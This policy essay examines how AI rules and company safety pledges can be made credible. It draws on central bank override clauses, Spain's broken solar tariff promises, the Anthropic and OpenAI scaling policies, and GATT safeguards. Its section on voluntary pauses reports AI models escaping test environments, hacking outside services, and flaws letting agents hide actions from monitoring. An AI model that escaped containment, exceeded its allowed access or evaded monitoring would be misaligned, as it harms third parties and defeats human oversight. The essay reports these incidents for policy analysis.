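In this example, the second equilibrium exists only if an override costs less than about 2.19. Above about 4.21, the override does worse than the rigid rule, but the loss never exceeds about 3.3. A drafter who is unsure of the cost should therefore err on the high side. The numbers are specific to this example, but the asymmetry seems important for AI rules, because nobody has much experience with the political cost of overriding them.

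Lohmann's central banker is less mechanical than the one in the example. The banker knows that the government might override the bank and accommodates the government when shocks are extreme, so the threat of an override can work without being carried out.

### When a simple cap is enough

An override lets the government break a fixed rule. A legislature could instead allow free choice up to a limit. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies when such a limit is the best policy, mainly using the example of a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend.

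The person will later learn θ, how urgently they need money at that point, which nobody else can observe. They will also give the future too little weight, multiplying its value by β, a number between 0 and 1. If an outsider could verify the need, a contract could specify the right spending for each θ. Since nobody can, the person has to decide in advance which choices to rule out.

A person with need θ is tempted to spend as much as a need of θ/β would justify. Near the top of the range, this is more than any real need could justify, so some cap on spending is worthwhile. Amador and colleagues prove that a cap with complete freedom below it is the best policy if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises to the point where the cap starts to bind. F(θ) is the probability that the need is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is its density. Roughly, greater needs must not become rare too suddenly.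 If temptation is mild, almost any distribution satisfies this condition.

The cap should start to bind at the level θ* where the average need at or above θ* equals θ*/β. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the cap binds about 27% of the time when β = 0.9. When β = 0.8, the temptation is stronger, so the cap should be tighter, and it binds half the time.

Amador and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to spending caps on governments. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe reach a similar result for a central bank with private information about the economy. A simple cap on inflation can give society the best outcome, but if the temptation to inflate is severe enough, the bank should have no discretion at all.

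For AI, a legislature could set a ceiling on training compute and let a regulator choose any limit below it. The regulator could tighten the limit as it learned more, but only the legislature could raise the ceiling. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's compute threshold without any such ceiling.

In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's other results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", a deliberately wasteful cost, even for the person with the greatest need. A costly override is similar, which suggests that a cap may sometimes need one.

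### The Bank of England's reserve power

The UK has had a legal override of this kind since 1998, when Parliament gave the Bank of England control over interest rates. The Treasury still defines price stability at least once a year, and the Bank decides how to achieve it. A government that wants higher inflation can therefore openly set a higher target without overriding the Bank.

Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury, after consulting the Bank's governor, direct monetary policy by order if it is satisfied that "the public interest" and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. The order goes before Parliament and lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it. Even with approval, it ends after three months. While it is in force, the Bank's duty to maintain price stability does not apply. Section 19 doesn't expressly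 prevent the Treasury from issuing a new order when the old one expires, which could weaken the time limit.

Parliament left "extreme" undefined. During the debates, members asked the responsible minister to apply the test to the previous 25 years. According to Salib and Skinner, she thought that the UK's chaotic exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would have failed it, but that an event like the Gulf War might pass because of its effect on oil supplies. Courts would probably be slow to second-guess the Treasury, since the law requires only that the Treasury be satisfied that the test is met. The main checks on the Treasury would therefore have to be publicity and the vote in Parliament.

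Gordon Brown, the chancellor who introduced the power, expected governments to use it "rarely, if at all", and as of 2020 none had. This fits Lohmann's model but is weak evidence for it, because the Bank may have taken the threat of an override into account, or governments may have agreed with the Bank whenever it mattered.

Political risk can discourage a government from using an override even when the procedure is simple. A 1946 law lets the Treasury give the Bank directions "in the public interest", with no duty to publish them, and until 1998 the power covered monetary policy. During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, Chancellor Alistair Darling asked whether he could use it to direct the Bank's emergency lending. His advisers thought it might be legal, but he feared that a public row with the governor would be disastrous. Broad powers also attract odd requests, such as one in 1953 from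 a member of Parliament who wanted the Treasury to make the Bank print banknotes with the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation.

The U.S. Treasury has no comparable legal power over monetary policy, but presidents have informally pressured the Federal Reserve. In November 2018, for example, President Trump hinted that he might fire its chair, Jerome Powell. Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow, public override might protect a central bank better than having no legal override at all. This is plausible, because such an override gives a government a lawful option in a real emergency and makes other pressure look more suspicious. But a comparison of two countries, one of which has never used its override, can't establish that it protects the bank better.

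### Where AI is different

Central bankers and their critics argue over the same published figures for prices and jobs. In AI, a government may claim that a rival is about to overtake it and keep the evidence secret. The costly override partly solves this problem, because the government faces the penalty for using it whether or not anyone believes the claim. But others must be able to see that the override has been used. If a government can secretly let a company exceed the compute limit, it faces almost no penalty, and the result in the model is the equilibrium with frequent overrides.

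Shocks to the economy also usually fade, so a three-month override makes sense for them, but news about AI may have lasting implications. If researchers discover that models below the compute limit are dangerous, those models will still be dangerous next year. Halac and Yared extend the work on commitment and flexibility to shocks that persist, and point out that fiscal constitutions can't specify what to do in every contingency. Lasting news requires an amendment, an adjustment, or a fixed term after which the parties renegotiate. Koremenos has studied such fixed terms in treaties.

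The model also has only one government, facing a public that forms expectations. An AI rule between states involves several governments, and each may respond to another's override by racing. Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses in trade agreements is closer to this situation.

The most serious difference is that some harms from AI can't be undone. A central bank can raise interest rates again after an override ends, but a government can't reverse a training run. In the worked example with an override cost of 3, allowing overrides improves on the rigid rule by only 0.12 on average, and the government overrides the rule a tenth of the time. If each override also caused more than about 1.2 in lasting harm, and the government ignored that harm when deciding whether to override, the rigid rule would be better.

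The UK Treasury's order overriding the Bank of England takes effect before Parliament votes on it, and lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. That is reasonable for interest rates, but a company could finish a dangerous training run within 28 days, so an override of a compute limit should need the legislature's approval before it takes effect.

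## Spain's solar payments: what broken promises cost

Between 2010 and 2014, Spain cut payments it had promised to solar plants. When a government does this, the plants' owners bear most of the loss and can't move the plants elsewhere, whereas everyone who holds money shares the cost when a central bank breaks its word on inflation. Foreign investors have since brought 52 claims against Spain under an energy treaty, and in November 2026 they were still in court trying to collect.

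### Why the life of a rule matters

A company builds a power plant only if it expects revenue to cover both construction and running costs. Once the plant is built, the company will keep operating it as long as revenue exceeds the running costs alone. Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, point out that a government can therefore push the price down almost to running costs without seizing anything or losing the service. This is the basic form of hold-up. In one of their examples, the company Azurix paid almost $440 million in 1999 to run water services in the Province of Buenos Aires. It gave up the concession after two years, claiming that the province had broken its promises on revenue.

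The longer an asset takes to pay for itself, the more chances a government has to break its promise. Suppose a solar plant costs €100 million to build and nothing to run, and its investors want a 5 percent return over 25 years. If the payments are certain, the investors need about €7.1 million a year. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that the government ends the payments for good, they need about €9.6 million, or 35 percent more. For equipment that lasts only four years, the same risk raises the required payment by about 8 percent.

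Paying investors more to cover the risk can also make the promise more tempting to break. Argentina raised telephone prices well above international levels before it privatized its telephone companies, then went back on parts of their licences, such as indexing prices to inflation. Other investors protect themselves by committing less capital. Spiller and Tommasi note that telecoms companies entering Eastern Europe built mobile networks before fixed ones. Mobile networks cost more in the long run but tied up much less capital, partly because customers bought their own handsets.

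### The tariffs, the boom and the cuts

In May 2007, Spain published Royal Decree 661/2007, which offered solar plants a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price well above the market price of electricity, for their first 25 years. According to the IEA's *Feed-in tariffs for electricity from renewable energy sources (Special regime)*, the grid operator bore the cost and could pass it on to consumers.

The decree came with a target of 400 MW of solar panels by 2010. By September 2007 Spain had reached 85 percent of that target, which started a 12-month countdown to lower tariffs. IJGlobal's *The cost of del sol* describes developers rushing to finish their plants before the countdown ended. Capacity rose from 690 MW in 2007 to 3,398 MW in 2008, more than eight times the target. Del Río and Mir-Artigues (2014) call this an investment bubble in *A Cautionary Tale*. Because investors clearly believed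 the promise, a badly set price became a very expensive mistake. The limit on quantity made it worse by giving developers a year's warning that tariffs would fall.

In September 2008 the government corrected the mistake for new plants by capping how much could be built and lowering the tariff as developers used up the quota. But it still had to pay for existing plants. Greentech Media's *Spain's Renewable Energy Odyssey* puts the cost of the whole scheme, including wind and other technologies, at about €6.5 billion in 2009. Regulated electricity prices were too low to cover the system's costs, so the shortfall accumulated as debt. Solar power was not the only cause, and expensive natural gas had contributed most in 2006 and 2007.

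Spain then cut payments to existing plants. In 2010 it capped the hours a year for which they could earn the tariff. In 2013 it abolished the tariff, and in 2014 it set new payments designed to give a standard plant what the government considered a reasonable return over its life, counting what the plant had already earned.

Spain has argued that these changes were necessary and proportionate, according to Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Spain had learned that solar panels were getting cheaper, which was a good reason to pay new plants less, but lower prices didn't reduce what the owners of old plants had already spent. For those plants, the new information was mostly about Spain's own finances, so the later cuts look more like hold-up than correction, even if the crisis was real.

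May and Chiappinelli (2022), in *Too Good to Be True*, modelled why Spain cut payments retrospectively while Germany kept its promises. In their initial estimates, based on 2012 data, Spain gained about €10 billion by breaking its promises and Germany gained about €8 billion by keeping them. The main difference was that Spain, in a financial crisis, discounted the future much more heavily. Spain also no longer wanted many new solar plants, so it had little to lose by scaring off potential investors.

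The damage to later investment seems to have been large. *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021) compared changes in investment in EU countries that cut subsidies retroactively with changes elsewhere, using data from 2000 to 2017. Retroactive cuts reduced the rate of investment by about 45 percent for solar panels and 16 percent for onshore wind. Mistrust may not explain the whole drop, though. Countries like Spain made the cuts during a debt crisis and also reduced support for new plants, and either could have discouraged investors who still trusted the government.

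### What the treaty added

Silván and Manzanedo (2025) report in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* that investors who sued in Spain's own courts lost almost every case. Foreign investors could also bring claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which governments wrote after the Cold War, mainly to protect energy investments in unstable former communist states. The treaty requires member governments to give foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment" and lets investors take a government to international arbitration. Many of the claims against Spain went to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Investors who win there can ask courts in other member countries to enforce the award.

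The treaty didn't protect investors against every change. The first tribunal to decide, in a case brought by Charanne and Construction Investments, considered only the 2010 cuts. It ruled for Spain because the investors could not legitimately expect the rules to stay the same for the whole life of their plants, according to PV Tech's *First international lawsuit ruling in favour of Spain’s feed-in tariff cuts*.

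A tribunal found, however, that Spain's 2013 reforms had fundamentally changed the rules, and in May 2017 it awarded the investment fund Eiser and a related company €128 million, as Cuatrecasas' *ICSID tribunal orders Spain to pay EUR128 million* (2017) explains. A review committee annulled the award in 2020 because one arbitrator had not disclosed his relationship with an expert. The investors refiled their claim, and in October 2025, about twelve years after Eiser began its case against Spain, a divided tribunal awarded them €262 million, as *Split Tribunal Says Spain Owes Investors 262M Euros After Resubmission* (Mealey's, 2025) reports.

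Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez (2026), in *2025 Arbitration Year In Review*, report that Spain has lost 27 of the 52 cases and is still challenging some of those losses. Investors who won have usually not been paid. In March 2025 the European Commission ruled that a €101 million award to the investor Antin was illegal state aid and barred Spain from paying it. The Commission reasons that compensation for a lost subsidy is itself a subsidy, while investors reply that it is damages for a broken treaty. EU courts have also held that an investor from one EU country cannot use the treaty to take another EU country to arbitration. According to LB.ua's *Іспанія перемогла у суді міжнародних інвесторів у справі про скасовані субсидії* (2026), a Belgian court in October 2026 overturned a decision that would have made Spain pay almost €76 million.

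Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with investors. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reports that US judges had issued 13 judgments against Spain by early October 2026. Spain is still appealing some of them. In 2023, a British court froze a Spanish state school in London. In June 2026, Blasket, a US fund that buys awards from investors who would rather have some money now, demanded documents from Adidas and Hilton about Spain's participation in the football World Cup.

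In June 2025 Spain paid Blasket about €32 million for an award first won by the Japanese company JGC. Gómez and colleagues call this Spain's first instance of compliance and say the Commission's concerns about state aid did not apply because JGC came from outside the EU. But coming from outside the EU is evidently not enough to avoid the Commission's opposition. According to Mediafax's *Ilustrația perfectă a absurdității*, the Commission has since sought permission to defend Spain in US proceedings over a €106 million award to another Japanese company, Eurus.

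All this made breaking the promise embarrassing and tiresome, but perhaps not very expensive. El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) puts the unpaid awards at €1.75 billion, while another El Español report puts the debt at €2.3 billion. Even the larger figure is only about a third of what the scheme cost in 2009 alone. The comparison is rough, because Spain didn't save the whole cost of the scheme and some claims are unresolved. Still, a penalty meant to deter a government in a crisis should probably be larger than this one and much quicker to collect.

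### Twenty more years

Spain left the Energy Charter Treaty on 17 April 2025. The treaty's survival clause protects investments made before that date for another 20 years. Without that clause, a government could announce its withdrawal, wait a year and then cut the payments, so investors in a plant with a 25-year life would have had little reason to rely on the treaty.

The same clause gives a government that regrets the treaty a reason to leave quickly rather than wait for a better one. Each year it stays, more investments gain protection and the 20-year period ends a year later. The EU had broader reasons for wanting to leave, including the protection the treaty gives fossil fuels. Its withdrawal took effect on 28 June 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025).

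An AI treaty with a similar clause would face the same problem. States that expected to want more freedom later would have an incentive to leave early, before they had built up obligations. A shorter clause, tied to how long the protected investments last, would weaken that incentive and give up little protection.

### Which institutions make regulation credible

Spain's investors needed a treaty because domestic law gave them so little protection. In their study of telephone regulation, Levy and Spiller looked for three restraints on arbitrary decisions: rules that limit what the regulator may decide, rules that make the regulatory system hard to change, and an independent body, usually a court, that can enforce both. A generous tariff or a clever pricing formula achieves little without these restraints.

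The right combination depends on the country. Where courts and civil servants are independent and politicians have reason to cooperate, a regulator can have considerable discretion. In *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) found that UK telecoms investment jumped even though the country had no constitutional protection for investors and little experience of regulating private utilities. They credit the British courts' tradition of upholding contracts. The regulator could still tighten price caps as competition and costs changed.

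Where these institutions are weaker, a country may need a rigid rule. Chile's 1982 electricity law fixed the real rate of return used in setting prices at 10 percent, whatever happened to interest rates. If even that isn't credible, public ownership may be the only option. Spiller and Tommasi add that rigid rules make sense when differences between politicians are larger than the fluctuations in economic and technological conditions. By that test, AI technology changes too fast for rigid technical rules, unless political parties are even further apart on AI than they usually are on electricity prices.

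Spain's promise was weak from the start because the government had set the tariff by decree and could replace it with another. The courts found no contract to enforce. Individual contracts with plant owners would have been harder to break.

### What AI companies sink

Like a solar plant, a data centre's building, cooling system and grid connection can't be moved and may last for decades. But the owner can ship or sell the chips, and newer chips make them obsolete within a few years, so investors should worry less about what a government might do in 2045. A company can also copy a trained model to another country in hours, though this doesn't avoid a law that applies to anyone selling in the original country.

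Compliance spending is harder to recover. A company can reuse some test results and trained staff in other countries, but it loses a legal defence available under only one statute if that statute is repealed, as companies that prepared early for Colorado's law discovered. An independent testing laboratory faces a greater risk, because it may have customers only while the law requires tests.

A government usually has less to gain from squeezing a data centre than Spain had from cutting solar payments, because it isn't paying the owner and it wants companies to keep building. Spiller and Tommasi expect hold-up to be most tempting where a sector needs little new investment, courts are weak and politicians think short term. Governments competing to attract data centres therefore have a strong reason to treat their owners well, but much less reason to worry about discouraging the next testing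 laboratory. So the investments that make AI safer may be the ones that most need legal protection.

An investor in a large data centre would like a lax rule to last, while an investor in a testing laboratory would like a strict one to last. Either might accept a somewhat worse rule if they knew how long it would apply. A legislature can offer that certainty without a 25-year promise, because five years would cover most of the useful life of today's chips.

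### Paying without freezing the law

The usual objection to protecting investors is that governments will avoid necessary regulation for fear of being sued. Friends of the Earth Europe wants states to remove this kind of arbitration from all their investment treaties and send investors to ordinary courts. In the case of AI, a government with good reason to lower its compute limit might hesitate if data centre owners could claim billions.

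Spain carried out its reforms and kept them despite claims worth more than €10 billion, so the threat of arbitration doesn't always stop a government from changing policy. But Spain is a rich country, and the Commission supported its refusal to pay. A poorer government might give up sooner. The overall effect is hard to measure because laws that ministers quietly decide not to propose leave little evidence.

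A government can limit compensation to specific promises. The Charanne ruling gives some support to this approach, since it rejected a general right to unchanged rules. But tribunals have not been consistent about which expectations they protect. In 2019 another tribunal awarded the energy company NextEra €290.6 million, partly because Spain had failed to protect the company's legitimate expectations. If drafters leave arbitrators to define "legitimate expectations", the government will not know which promises bind it until it loses a case.

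An AI law could instead specify what the government must pay if it breaks a particular promise. For example, the law could require the government to repay a licensed laboratory's unrecovered construction costs if it abolishes mandatory testing within eight years. The government could still change the law, as the US Congress could in *Winstar*, but it would have to pay for the change. An EU country should get the Commission to approve the arrangement beforehand, or it could end up like Spain, owing money it isn't allowed to pay.

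Data centre owners should get a narrower promise. If the government insured them against any tightening of the compute limit, they would have little reason to avoid building facilities that might soon be too dangerous to use as planned. Their permits could state that the limit may fall without compensation when there is new evidence of danger. A lower limit would cost them much less than the 2013 reforms cost solar plant owners, because a solar plant can only sell electricity, while the chips could still be used to train smaller models or run existing ones.

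## Company safety pledges: promises their authors can rewrite

An AI company can change its own safety pledge with a board vote, and outsiders have no contract to enforce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Spain, by contrast, needed new decrees to cut its solar payments, and foreign investors could challenge the cuts before arbitrators.

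### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic pledged to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't show that a model fell well short of such a capability, it had to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft, called ASL-3.

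If Anthropic couldn't apply ASL-3 immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

This was a demanding promise, but Anthropic could change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, could propose changes, and the board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that could not veto them. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

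Anthropic amended its safety policy early on. Anthropic (2026) discloses that the company once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy allowed six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, the company also narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It extended the deadline because frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and it narrowed the standard because it thought would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to get a stolen copy. These reasons may well be right, but an opportunistic company would also relax a standard just as it started to apply.

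### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the stricter, industry-wide standard alone, and it has dropped its general pledge to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards.

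Two narrower pledges to delay development remain, both concerning "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
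- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The first pledge can expire before the safeguards are ready. If Anthropic led by three months and considered a lead of less than one month insignificant, it would have to wait at most two months. Neither pledge covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

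The old footnote also made an allowance for careless rivals, so Anthropic gave up less than a reader of the headline promise might think. The main change is that Anthropic may now continue unless one of the two situations applies, whereas before it had to pause unless it first amended the policy. Anthropic made the change in advance, saying that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

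Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its test results were ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

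The first reason reflects real learning, which justifies rewriting the tests. The other two reasons were less surprising. Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that a single company probably couldn't put some later safeguards in place alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. A state that tried to leave a treaty on these grounds would struggle under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, because it had foreseen the difficulty.

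*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. That is fair, but it means accepting the critics' main point, that the old pledge was not a credible commitment. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise as that moment seemed to be getting closer. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic announced the new version on the day it took effect, so anyone who had relied on the pledge, such as an employee who joined because of it, got no notice period.

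Version 3.0 makes one kind of backsliding more awkward. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies are creating anyway, it must explain the comparison, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This resembles a rule that lets a government override its central bank but makes doing so difficult. How difficult Anthropic's rule makes backsliding depends on whether the Trust would ever refuse approval.

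Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. It gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. It had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the two pledges don't cover.

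Anthropic also redefined "highly capable" more than once. Under the July version, a large boost from AI tools doesn't count if other factors slow research enough to keep overall progress steady. The definition is hard to get right, but the two pledges apply only to highly capable models, so whoever edits the definition also decides when the company has to wait.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI also allowed for rivals' actions when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards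 "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause, among other things.

OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's old footnote because it is triggered by a rival's release, which is public. The footnote depended on whether a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold, which outsiders can rarely tell. OpenAI also set a minimum for its own safeguards, although that minimum could be very low if the rival were reckless enough.

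The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds if several companies adopt it. Suppose five companies each find that relaxing their safeguards would raise the total risk by 2 percent. Each could reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they would raise it by about 10 percent. If companies expect one another to use such clauses, they also have less reason to prepare for the strict standard, much as expected overrides undid the rule in the central bank example.

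OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it can rewrite them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to revise the framework. OpenAI's plans for complying with laws such as the EU AI Act are in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so most of the promises that go beyond the law are in the document it can change more freely.

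### Pauses that no law required

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own framework.

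Anthropic had incidents of its own. On 31 August 2026, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, suspending training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of AI agents to attack its defences during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

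These pauses are evidence that voluntary restraint is possible despite competition. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it paused again a month later.

However, OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Models that break into other companies' systems expose their developer to lawsuits, angry customers and investigations. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The old pledges were meant for a harder case, in which the danger falls mostly on outsiders, nothing has gone visibly wrong yet, and the fix could take many months. A company with a two-month lead can pause for 11 days and keep more than four-fifths of that lead.

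OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to resume training, and announced the decision only on 23 October, 22 days later. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes.

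### Why a company might want a law that binds its rivals

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does, and a company that pauses alone gets 0.

If carrying on alone is worth 2, each company wants to pause as long as the other does. A conditional pledge can work here, because pausing is the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to pause. But evidence that every rival will pause becomes harder to get as the number of rivals grows. A company that gives each of four rivals an independent 90 percent chance of pausing can be only about 66 percent sure that all four will. Some company also has to go first, because if each promised only to match the others' safeguards, they could all keep their promises without having any safeguards.

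If carrying on alone is worth 4, carrying on is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both companies carry on and get 1. If a law fines any company more than 1 for carrying on, both pause and each gets 3, so both would lobby for that law. But a company that faced the fine alone would pause and get 0, so it has good reason to oppose a law that leaves its rival out.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* gives another reason to regulate every company. It studies one company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second that adapts it into a product. A weak standard for the second company alone can make the product less safe, because the first can invest less in safety and leave the second to reach the minimum. Here too, companies prefer some regulations to none. Because the companies are partners rather than rivals, the paper is better support for wide coverage than for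 any claim about races.

Without a law, rivals could still deter each other from cheating if they noticed it quickly. Suppose a company secretly carries on for a fraction d of the period, and then its rival finds out and both carry on. The cheater gets 4d + (1 − d), or 1 + 3d, which is less than the 3 it would get if both paused only if d is below two-thirds. OpenAI said nothing for 22 days about the end of its 11-day pause, which is far too slow by this test. A rival that had stopped training in response could have stayed idle for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

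In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a proposal that would help with this problem. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Starting with evaluators is sensible because a company can accept them without falling far behind competitors, and coordination on pace would hardly be credible without them.

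Companies can also ask for regulation because it keeps out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned that they may use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company's specific requests give some indication of its motive. If it wants a commitment, it should accept rules that apply only to the largest developers, including itself, whereas if it wants to keep out competitors, it should prefer paperwork that every start-up has to complete. In its policy, Anthropic asks for outside oversight of all relevant frontier developers and for an effort to spare smaller ones, which fits better with wanting a commitment.

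### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee the results.

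Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. The accord also sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. It achieves more than separate pledges because the companies have accepted the same kinds of checks as their rivals, but each can still decide how demanding its own checks will be.

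The FTC may provide some enforcement. It is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A company that secretly broke a published pledge might have deceived its customers, but probably not if it had openly rewritten the pledge first. The threat of an FTC case could keep companies honest about their current policies without stopping them from weakening those policies. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less.

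The signatories met administration officials on 3 December. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date too. The companies did not agree to a binding limit on training compute like those in the draft treaties on superintelligence, and none of the announced dates is a deadline for auditors to publish anything.

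## Trade agreements and AI law: safeguards and national security exceptions

Governments that trade with one another have accepted binding limits, unlike the companies that signed the White House Accord. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947, and each promised to keep its tariffs on particular goods below fixed ceilings. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has run the system since 1995.

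These promises have lasted partly because a government can suspend one without leaving the agreement. Suppose cheap imports are about to close a country's last shoe factories just before an election. If the government's only choices were to keep its shoe tariff low or quit GATT, it might quit, and its exporters would lose the low tariffs they get from other members. An escape clause lets it raise the shoe tariff temporarily and keep its other promises.

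### Suspending a tariff promise

GATT's main escape clause is Article XIX, and governments call a tariff or quota imposed under it a safeguard. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards sets out what the government in the example would have to do.

Before a country can use a safeguard to restrict imports of shoes, for example, it must apply an injury test. A national authority investigates in public, hears from importers, exporters and shoemakers, and publishes its reasons. It must find that shoe imports have risen because of developments the negotiators didn't foresee, and that they are causing or threatening "serious injury" to the industry. The authority looks at sales, output, profits and jobs, and it can't blame imports for damage that something else caused, such as a change in fashion. If the injury hasn't happened yet, it must be clearly imminent.

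The higher tariff can last up to four years, or up to eight if the authority finds that the industry still needs it and is adjusting. If it lasts more than a year, the government must lower it gradually. After it ends, the government normally can't impose another safeguard on shoes for as long as the first one lasted, or for two years if that is longer.

Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study trade agreements in which each government alone knows how much political pressure it is under. The waiting period between safeguards gives a government a reason to be honest about that pressure, because if it uses a safeguard for a minor problem, it may be unable to use one for a serious problem two years later.

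A government that imposes a safeguard should also offer the exporting countries compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides can't agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions of about the same value. Since 1995, however, they have had to wait three years before retaliating if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

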